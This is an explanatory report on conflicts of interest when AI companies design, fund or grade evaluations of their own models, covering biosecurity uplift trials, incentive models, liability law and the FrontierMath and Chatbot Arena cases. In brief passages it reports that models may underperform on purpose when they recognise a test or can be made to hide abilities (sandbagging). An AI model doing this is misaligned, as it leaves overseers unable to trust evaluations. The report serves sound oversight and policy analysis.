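# Conflicts of interest in developing the evaluations used to judge AI models

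## What does developing an AI evaluation involve, and who does it?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluations range from exam questions that a computer marks in an afternoon to two-month laboratory studies with human participants. With each new model, AI companies publish the results of their own tests in documents called model reports or system cards, which can be two hundred pages long.

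Much now depends on those results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that tests for dangerous capabilities are a key part of the companies' own safety policies, their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The results also shape products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the model's advanced biology skills as the reason for restricting access to some biological research functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI used its own evaluation to judge its Astra model's level.

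### Building one test

Suppose an evaluation is meant to test whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Before writing any test items, the designers need to work out how the harm would come about: who the attacker is, what stops that person today, and at which step a chatbot could remove the obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, calls this risk modelling in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone actor mainly gains information and troubleshooting help and still has to do the physical work, while an organised group can pool its skills and turn the same information into something usable. A test built around a lone novice can therefore give reassuring results without examining the risk from groups.

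Designers then choose the tasks. They cannot ask volunteers to build a pathogen, so they pick harmless stand-ins and have to show that these resemble the real thing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. It split 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a group with internet access and a group that also had the leading AI models. Over eight weeks, without instruction, the participants worked on pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA, which together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core steps, compared with five of the 76 without it.

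In the same month, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. Both projects are uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do with and without a model's help, and they used some of the same models. But Zhang and colleagues' participants solved problems on a computer and did no laboratory work. Two people who each read a different one of these papers could come away with opposite views of the risk. Results vary just as much in the wider literature. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists findings that range from no evidence of uplift among eight people in a laboratory to a 2.53-fold gain in a trial with Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns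 against comparing such figures directly, because the study designs differ so much.

Someone also has to choose what the model is compared with. The control group in the laboratory trial had search engines and YouTube. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the AI company compared a pre-launch version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. This design measures how much Beam's release would add to the existing risk. A model could therefore appear to add little risk while giving novices a great deal of help, as long as Kimi K3 gave about as much. Reflection used the result as one input to its judgement of Beam's biological risk, and disclosed that the trial involved no laboratory work and lacked statistical significance.

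Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, through prompting, tools or further training. Too little of it makes a capable model look weak. In the laboratory trial, the models ran without their safety classifiers (the filters that block dangerous requests) and every participant had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, because versions with safeguards tended to refuse. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, but estimated that in one biological design task the human competitors had two to ten times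 the resources that Anthropic allowed the model. A newer difficulty, noted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), is that a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it, so a low score can be hard to interpret.

Human experts do the marking, or a second AI model does it using a rubric that experts wrote. Experts do not always agree, so when only a few are used, the choice of experts can determine the result. When Anthropic had specialists rate Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons on a scale from 0 to 4, two of them likened it to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0.

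A threshold is the result at which a company or government should add safeguards or hold a model back. Companies usually write theirs in words. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. No test score corresponds to that description, so the company also sets numerical marks on individual tests. On two long virology tasks the mark was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology quiz with images the mark was the human experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. On a task about evading the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA, the mark was meeting all the criteria for all ten pathogens, and the model did so for one. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold, and treated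 it as though it had.

Evaluators can also change the pass mark after a test. Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure after the sessions had ended, because they had given participants too little starting material to reach it. They did this before they knew who had been in which group, so they had little opportunity to favour one result. The tasks proved harder than they expected. They had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core steps, but so few people did that, by their own calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A test that is too hard or too small tends to find no difference even if one exists, and "no significant uplift" is a convenient result for a developer to report in a system card.

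The last part of an evaluation is the report. McCaslin and colleagues drew up a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. It covers, among other things, which results would rule a capability in or out, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how the human comparison group performed, how long staff had to interpret the results before launch, and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. The checklist grades the reporting rather than the test, so a poor test can score well if it is fully described. Some details have to be kept from the public. Canada's AI safety institute, in an article that UK AISI summarises, argues for being open about methods while withholding sensitive weapons-related data. McCaslin and colleagues propose that companies show such details to an independent body and publish that body's statement. UK AISI drafts its report, including the kinds of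 claim it expects to make, before it starts work on the model, a practice known as preregistration.

### Developing, running and interpreting

Developing an evaluation means choosing the risk, the tasks, the methods, the scoring and the pass mark. Running it means putting a model through the test, and interpreting it means deciding what to conclude from the score. Different organisations can do each job. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls control over the test "design authority" and divides it further. An organisation with framework authority decides what counts as harm and how to measure it. One with content authority supplies tasks or data within a framework set by someone else. The paper's example is a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, in which Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing while Singapore and the United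 Kingdom led the exercise and the main testing.

The work on Anthropic's biology tests is divided in the same way. The company developed the long virology tasks with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science. The virology quiz came from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. But Anthropic decides which scores count as notable, and it recently updated its version of the quiz so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. It also plans to drop the DNA-screening test because it doubts that a good score means the biology would work. That may well be a sound reason, but choosing which tests to retire is also part of test design, and Anthropic is making that choice about tests of its own models.

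*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, explains why designing an evaluation is hard to separate from running it and interpreting the results. Interpreting a score correctly can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. Elicitation often proceeds by trial and error on one particular model, so designing the test requires as much access to the model as running it does.

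### First, second and third parties

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluators by their relation to the developer. The first party is the developer itself, second parties are contractors it hires, and third parties are outside evaluators. According to the report, third parties are particularly valuable because of their "lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". Most people in the field use "third party" more loosely. Thurnherr and colleagues, for example, include organisations that get part of their income from the companies they test.

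AI developers still do most of the evaluation work themselves. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes risk assessment as a job for internal teams that outsiders can complement. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said more critically that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

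A few outside evaluators come up repeatedly. METR, a Californian nonprofit, measures how much work AI models can do on their own, and tested Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for models that deceive their users or developers. SecureBio builds biology tests, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how it examined that OpenAI model before launch. AISI, which the British government founded in 2023, tests models for misuse, loss of human control and weak safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Britain and the United States both belong to a ten-member international network on AI measurement, whose guidance, NAAIMES (2026), calls third-party evaluators crucial to the adoption of advanced AI.

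### What a conflict of interest is

Conflicts of interest have been studied for longer in medicine than in AI. A committee of the US National Academies defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" to professional judgement. This definition concerns a person's position rather than their conduct. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest*, the conflict exists whether or not the competing interest actually influences anyone, and the University of New Mexico tells its researchers that finding a conflict does not imply unethical behaviour. An engineer who owns shares in the company whose model she tests therefore has a conflict of interest, however carefully she works.

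The most obvious conflicts of interest are financial, and come from shares, fees or the hope of another contract. Organisational conflicts come from a person's place in an institution. A test team may answer to managers who have already fixed a launch date, and McCaslin and colleagues describe teams working under intense time pressure to meet commercial schedules. Personal conflicts come from friendships, former colleagues, career hopes and convictions, and can bias an evaluation in either direction. A biosecurity researcher who has warned about AI for years has a reputation at stake, and may be slow to accept a finding of no uplift.

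According to Thurnherr and colleagues, how much this matters depends on the size of the possible harm and whether an outsider can check the work.

### Four ways to get a test made

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to develop a test. A government body such as AISI can do it alone. Such a body is independent of the companies, can keep secrets and can use classified information, but the work is expensive and doesn't help other test designers grow. The government body can also develop the test with outside experts it hires. This brings in specialised knowledge and leaves officials well placed to supervise, but it requires more coordination and, again, a large budget.

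Governments, foundations or companies can instead fund third parties to work independently. Several groups can then try experimental methods and repeat each other's studies, though the funder has less control over quality and the designers are less accountable to the public. Finally, the AI company can develop the test itself, voluntarily or because a law requires it. This costs little, and the company already has the expertise and the model. But the company also has the clearest conflict of interest, and outsiders see little of how it did the work.

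The scheme sorts tests mainly by who designs them and less by who funds them, so a grant from a charity and a grant from the company under test fall under the same heading. Anthropic's virology tasks, which a company developed with outside specialists, do not fit neatly into any category. Staff of SecureBio, Apollo Research and AISI helped write the memo, and all three organizations could receive work under these proposals.

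Thurnherr and colleagues propose that governments fund several third parties to build the novice bioweapon test, which needs biological expertise but no state secrets. Governments might also require companies to build tests that others can verify. They assumed that such a study would be fairly cheap. The trial by Hong and colleagues needed paid participants and 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. It was funded by the charity Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

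## Why might a company build a weaker test than the public needs?

A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues is expensive, and its results may delay a company's next launch. A set of multiple-choice questions costs far less and is less likely to reveal a problem. The company pays for the better test and for any delay that follows, while many of the people the test might protect are neither its customers nor its shareholders. These incentives can lead a company to build a weaker test than the public would want, even if everyone who works on it is honest.

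### What the company gains and what society gains

Suppose a company is choosing between a lax test and a rigorous one that costs K more. The new model has a serious hazard with probability p, and the rigorous test's chance of detecting that hazard is higher by D. An undetected hazard causes total harm L, and the company bears a share s of that harm through lawsuits, lost sales and damage to its reputation. If the company detects the hazard, it delays the launch, at a cost of C, and fixes the problem, which prevents the harm.

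The choice of test matters only when the hazard exists and the rigorous test catches it where the lax one would not. The probability of that is D times p. In that event the company pays C and avoids its own share of the harm, sL. It therefore gains from the rigorous test when

Dp(sL − C) > K.

Society avoids the whole harm, so it gains when

Dp(L − C) > K.

The two conditions differ only in s, the share of the harm L that falls on the company. The rest, (1 − s)L, falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, and the company has no financial reason to count it.

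In an invented example, the chance of a hazard is 2%, and the rigorous test raises the chance of detecting it by 60 percentage points. The hazard would cause $10 billion in harm, of which the company would bear 5%, or $500 million. Delay would cost $400 million, and the rigorous test costs an extra $5 million.

The rigorous test has a 1.2% chance (2% × 60%) of changing the outcome. If it does, society gains $9.6 billion, so the expected benefit to society is $115.2 million, or about $110 million after subtracting the cost of the test. The company gains only $100 million, so its expected benefit is $1.2 million, and after paying for the test its expected loss is $3.8 million. It therefore chooses the lax test, and would choose the rigorous one only if its share of the harm rose above about 8.2%.

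With these figures, the company would want the rigorous test only if it put the chance of a hazard above about 8.3%, while society would want it at any chance above about 0.09%.

If the company's share of the harm is below 4%, the harm would cost it less than the delay. It would then be better off not knowing about the hazard, even if the rigorous test were free. This assumes that the company would act on a hazard it found. It could launch anyway, but its own safety policy may commit it to act, and a written record of the finding would help anyone who later sued.

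Modest changes to the numbers can reverse the company's decision. None of the changes below reverses society's.

| Change to the example | Society's net gain ($m) | Company's net gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110.2 | −3.8 |
| Company bears 10% of the harm | 110.2 | 2.2 |
| Delay costs $50m | 114.4 | 0.4 |
| Company reuses the test on ten similar models (gain per model) | 114.7 | 0.7 |
| Delay and fixes prevent only half the harm | 50.2 | −6.8 |
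| Rigorous test adds one percentage point of false alarms | 106.3 | −7.7 |

The last two rows cover what the formulas leave out. Detecting a hazard may not avert all the harm, because the fix may fail or a rival may release a model with the same ability. A rigorous test may also wrongly flag a safe model. In the example, 98% of models are safe, so even a small rise in the rate of false alarms would affect many models. If the rigorous test raised false alarms by about 28 percentage points, that would cancel society's whole gain from using it, and the lax test would be better for everyone.

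The formulas also use the same C for both sides, which is unrealistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Those lost sales are a cost to the company, but for society they are mostly a transfer from one firm to another. Competition therefore makes the company's C too high from society's point of view. But a delay also deprives users of any benefit the model would have brought them, and the company's accounts show only part of that loss.

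Probably no company makes decisions with such a formula. Nobody knows p or L precisely, and the people who estimate them may be the same people who want to launch. The formula shows the direction of the financial incentive, but not how often companies act on it.

### How an honest team can end up with a weak test

Leading AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Most of the decisions involved are judgement calls that a reasonable person could make either way. If each one slightly favours what is convenient for the company, the final result can be very inaccurate even if nobody lied.

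The bias can begin with the choice of which risks to test. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible. A team that has to show readiness by a deadline will naturally choose hazards that already have a test. Harms that develop slowly are easily left out. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, builds up over months of conversation, so a fixed set of questions before release cannot detect it. A company can omit such harms and still report truthfully that its model passed every test.

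Elicitation leaves even more room, because there is always another prompt or tool to try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when people asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release. A team that tested only in plain English might have recorded the model as safe. A team that is tired, short of time and looking at a reassuring score has strong reasons to stop testing.

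The same thing can happen when teams check their work. People look for a bug in the test when a score is alarming, but they tend to put a reassuring score straight into the report. Suppose a model sits exactly on the threshold, so each run has an even chance of scoring above it. If the team reruns the test only when the score is above the threshold, and reports the second score, the chance of reporting a score above the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. This happens even though each run is fair and rerunning a surprising result is normally good practice.

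The choice of tasks and pass marks can also weaken a test. The Frontier Model Forum describes several faults that outside reviewers should look for in a company's tests. A hacking exercise may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack a real system. Tasks may be so hard that a dangerous model fails them, or may assume only one level of user skill. A high threshold has much the same effect as a test that misses a dangerous ability, because nobody treats the ability as a hazard even though the test detects it. If a threshold is written in words, a company can also look at a score and then decide that it does not quite fit the description.

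If a test gives a bad result several months before a launch, the company has to change its plan, but a week before, it may have to break promises to customers while a competitor goes first. Testing early therefore lowers the delay cost, C, and in the invented example the rigorous test becomes worthwhile for the company once C falls below about $83 million. Testing early also leaves more time for elicitation.

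Finally, the company decides what to publish. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms that can pay to find out how harmful their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers become warier of a firm that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never did the test. Withholding a bad result therefore hurts the firm less than publishing it would.

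Polinsky and Shavell show that requiring firms to publish all their test results can lead them to test less, because a firm that has to reveal bad results gets less value from testing. In their model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can turn out better for society. Mandatory disclosure would not reduce testing if the government could also control how much testing firms do, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. A rule requiring AI companies to publish their test results could therefore encourage weaker tests unless it also covers the quality of the testing.

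In their model, the harm falls on the buyers, so they have good reason to avoid a risky product. But the victims of an AI-assisted pathogen would mostly be people who had bought nothing from the company. Its customers might not care much about the risk, in which case the company would lose even less by staying silent.

Even with complete data, a team can reason its way to the conclusion it prefers. The Forum's list of common flaws includes treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, using supportive data while dismissing contradictory findings, and being overconfident about what attackers can't do. People make these ordinary errors more readily when the conclusion suits them.

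### Why companies may understate danger and overstate ability

AI companies also publish capability benchmarks, which test how well a model writes code or solves mathematics problems. A high score on these helps sell the model, so the company has reason to try many prompts, provide good tools, allow plenty of computing time and report the best configuration. A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities may instead lead to a delay, expensive safeguards or attention from regulators, so the same company has reason to stop at the first adequate attempt.

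If a company gave its model ten attempts and tools on a coding benchmark, but one attempt and no tools on a hacking test, someone should ask why. There can be good reasons, such as the cost of human experts. But the two tests draw on many of the same skills, so a company that knows how to get the best out of its model on one also knows how to do it on the other.

The direction of the bias depends on which result would hurt the company, and that varies among safety tests. In a test of safeguards, a high score may mean that the model refused most dangerous requests. That result is good for the company, so the temptation is to overstate the score, for instance by using weak attacks. The incentive is mixed when a dangerous result also shows that the model is capable. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is a hazard, but security firms will pay for it, and a company may be happy to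 announce that its model is that powerful. Companies also sometimes accept the interpretation that is worse for them, as Anthropic did when it was unsure about Mythos 5.1 and known weapons.

When a model scores poorly, outsiders have trouble telling whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to detect it. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research showing that a model can be made to hide specific abilities or aim for a chosen score. When a company's interests differ from the public's, their memo recommends asking whether a public body could detect that a test did not work, and how long that would take.

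### The case for letting companies build the tests

Companies should still have a role in test design, because they know things about their models that nobody else does. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, lists this advantage first, saying that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and of how they developed them. A team that has watched a model through months of training knows which prompts confuse it, which tools it uses well and where it has recently improved. An outsider with two weeks of access has to rediscover all of this, and may report a low score only because time ran out.

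A company also has easier access to its own models. A dangerous-capability test often needs a version of the model without its safeguards, which the company can run on its own machines. Before giving that version to an outsider, the company has to trust the outsider's security. The Forum adds that an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the prompts and scoring rules, to repeat a test exactly, and that these are often hard to provide. Some of this material is commercially secret, and some could help an attacker.

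Companies can also be quick. They can test a model during training, when there is still time to change it, and retest it after each change. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that if a serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so. They also note that government agencies tend to be careful with public money and slow to build skills in a new field, while private firms can invest in methods that may not work.

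If companies stopped building tests, many tests would not exist. According to the Forum, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, their methods vary in quality, and experts who understand both elicitation and a field such as virology are scarce. Even Kalkar and colleagues, who argue for better independent evaluation, accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough. Checking whether a model drafts polite emails, for example, does not require an independent evaluator.

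This case is strong regardless of the Forum's interest in making it, but it applies much better to some parts of a test than to others. Knowing a model well does not show a company where a terrorist group gets stuck when it tries to grow a virus. The Forum itself says that outsiders are particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where companies may lack data and expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and lists developers' limited ability to foresee the external risks of their systems as a weakness of internal evaluation, separate from any bad incentive. A company's knowledge is most useful for elicitation, where outsiders also find it hardest to see how much effort the company made.

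### What pushes companies towards rigour

In the example, the company's share of the harm would only have to rise from 5% to a little over 8% for the rigorous test to pay for itself. Several forces could raise it that much, though their effect depends on the kind of harm.

For ordinary mistakes, customers are probably the most reliable of these forces. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The AI company therefore has a reason to invest in safety even if it faces no liability or bad press itself.

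But the agencies keep part of the benefit when they bargain over the price, so the AI company may still invest less than is best for the industry or the market as a whole. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and may drive the company out of the market. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. That limit matters because a travel agency has no special reason to pay extra for an AI model that is less useful to bioterrorists.

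A company's concern for its reputation can protect people who are not its customers, but only if they can tell who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of another person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm and may never have dealt with the company. A public scandal can strengthen the company's incentive to prevent such harm, but it usually comes after the harm has occurred.

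Some people who build safety tests would resign rather than put their names to a bad one, and replacing them is expensive, so the company has a reason to avoid weak tests. Staff can also see choices that outsiders can't, such as how long the team spent trying to draw out the model's full abilities. But they may own shares in the company, and their managers may decide what they work on next.

The prospect of outside review may also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that companies that expect such a review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier in development. In the example, if someone else is likely to find the hazard anyway, the company saves less by not looking for it and would rather find it early, while a delay would still cost little.

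### Liability, and why the best-informed may still do too little

The law is the most direct way to make a company pay for harm to strangers. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out its limits in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In his model, each firm knows how much harm it could cause, while the regulator knows only how such harm varies across firms. This seems to imply that firms should decide for themselves how careful to be, with the threat of a lawsuit to deter carelessness.

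Shavell shows that the threat of lawsuits fails to make firms careful enough, for two reasons. A firm may never be sued, because nobody can trace the harm to it or because the harm is spread thinly over many people. And a firm that loses in court cannot pay more than it owns. Ideally, a firm would weigh the cost of care against the whole expected harm. Instead, it weighs that cost against what it expects to pay, which is the chance of an accident, times the chance of a lawsuit, times the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. It therefore takes too little care, even though it understands the risk perfectly.

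Testing is one kind of care, so the argument applies to it too. If legal damages were the company's only loss, its 5% share in the invented example could mean that it has ample money but only a one-in-twenty chance of having to pay, or that it is certain to pay but owns only $500 million. Once the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns, a larger disaster adds nothing to the damages it expects to pay, so its incentive to build a good test stops growing when the public's interest in one is greatest.

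Courts can correct for the first problem by raising damages. According to Shavell's dictionary entry *liability for accidents* (2008), if an injurer pays only one time in twenty, damages should be twenty times the harm. In the example, that would be $200 billion, which few companies could pay, so the second problem would return.

Negligence, the usual legal standard, can also be hard to apply. A company is negligent only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have, so the court has to be able to judge how much care it took. Shavell notes that some behaviour, such as research and development, is hard to write into such a standard. The design of an AI test may well be another example. A judge can easily establish that a company tested its model, but will find it much harder to tell whether the company tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities.

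Regulation avoids these problems because the firm has to meet the standard before any harm occurs, whatever its assets. But in Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell which firms are riskier, so it sets one standard suited to the average risk. As a result, safe firms take more precautions than they need to and dangerous firms take too few.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what the system costs to run. For AI, knowledge of the risk generally favours leaving decisions to the company. For a harm such as an engineered pandemic, the company might be unable to pay and might never be sued, which both favour regulation. Running costs can favour liability, since courts act only after harm has occurred.

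Shavell finds that it is usually best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator sets a lower minimum than it would if regulation were used alone, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. This works only if the threat is reasonably strong. If firms are very unlikely to pay damages, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the regulator's standard.

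He also considers a case in which the regulator knows something that firms do not. If firms underestimate a danger common to all of them, they take even less care than their weak incentives would suggest. An AI company might make this mistake if a government had secret intelligence about groups seeking biological weapons. The company would know its model better than any official but still underestimate the harm it could do.

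A regulator may still choose the wrong test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American product rules that required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the brake cables would last.

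## What has happened when companies built, funded or graded the tests of their own models?

A company can have a strong interest in a test result and still report it accurately. To show bias, someone has to find that a test or report favoured the company, usually by comparing it with an independent measurement or with the company's private records. Few of the public cases meet that standard. In most, the company could have influenced the result but nobody can tell whether it did, and in others someone simply made the test badly.

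### A mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch did not publish the problems, so that companies could not train their models on the answers. Leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them (Fortune, 2025).

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper about the benchmark, thanking OpenAI for its support. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online post that drew attention to the arrangement, the paper's four earlier versions had not mentioned the company, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding.

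*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which Epoch AI published in January 2025, explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with anyone else or to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, Epoch asked for permission to disclose that involvement, and it received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

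Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the post, calling the lack of openness a mistake and saying that the institute should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Several readers answered that this promise did not go far enough. A company that can run a test as often as it likes can try many versions of a model and keep whatever raises the score, without training on the questions. A rival that gets one score at launch can't do this. OpenAI denied using the data to guide the development of o3 at all.

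Nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's score, because the held-out set was not ready. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for the result until it ran its own test.

Epoch ran that test in April 2025, and the released version of o3 scored about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's 25% has several innocent explanations. When OpenAI announced the 25%, its research chief attributed it to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model had a great deal of computing time for each problem. The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI had tested a pre-release model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given the model better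 tools, and that OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

Wenda Zhou, who works at OpenAI, said that the company had adjusted the released model to be cheaper and more useful, as Candid.Technology reported. Results from the ARC Prize Foundation's separate reasoning test support this, since they also showed the released o3 to be weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. The episode therefore shows that OpenAI led its announcement with the best score of a model the public never received, but not that it exploited its access to the answers.

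The held-back problems allow a more direct check. If having the solutions helps OpenAI, its models should do better on the problems it has solutions for than on the held-back ones. Epoch has published this comparison for two later models. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
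| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro had been fitted to the problems OpenAI could see. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither difference for GPT-5.4 was statistically significant.

That is reassuring, but the check is weak. OpenAI has 237 of the 290 solutions in Tiers 1–3, which leaves only 53 problems for comparison. With so few, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the true advantage could be zero or as much as 25 points. In Tier 4, the held-back problems may be easier, which would hide any advantage. Comparing how models from Anthropic or Google score on the same two groups of problems would help settle this, because those companies have seen neither set of solutions. OpenAI had an opportunity to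 inflate its FrontierMath scores, but nobody has shown that it did.

The benchmark also had errors in 42% of its problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors affected every company's models, and there is no sign that they favoured OpenAI.

Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and access alongside the scores. It has also changed the terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns this benchmark, and anyone can buy access to the programs that check the answers. OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026. A company under test is still paying, but it no longer gets ownership or exclusive access.

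### Many attempts and one published score

A company can also gain an advantage on a test that it neither designed nor paid for, if it can choose which result the public sees. Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores and ranks the models. If model A has a score of *a* and model B has a score of *b*, the expected chance that a voter prefers A is

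1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 17 points therefore means winning about 52% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data covering two million of these contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before launching its Llama 4 models. Google had tested ten, the startup Reka one, and academic laboratories none. The companies could then release one variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

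Each score reflects a model's strength plus some luck in who voted. The highest of many scores is likely to reflect good luck as well as strength. To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

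Arena, as the site's operator is now called, disputed much of this. It said that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere, where most of the study's authors work, test nine models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI had tested.

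The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two different results for their simulation. A summary puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for twenty. Arena replied that these figures depend on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users voted.

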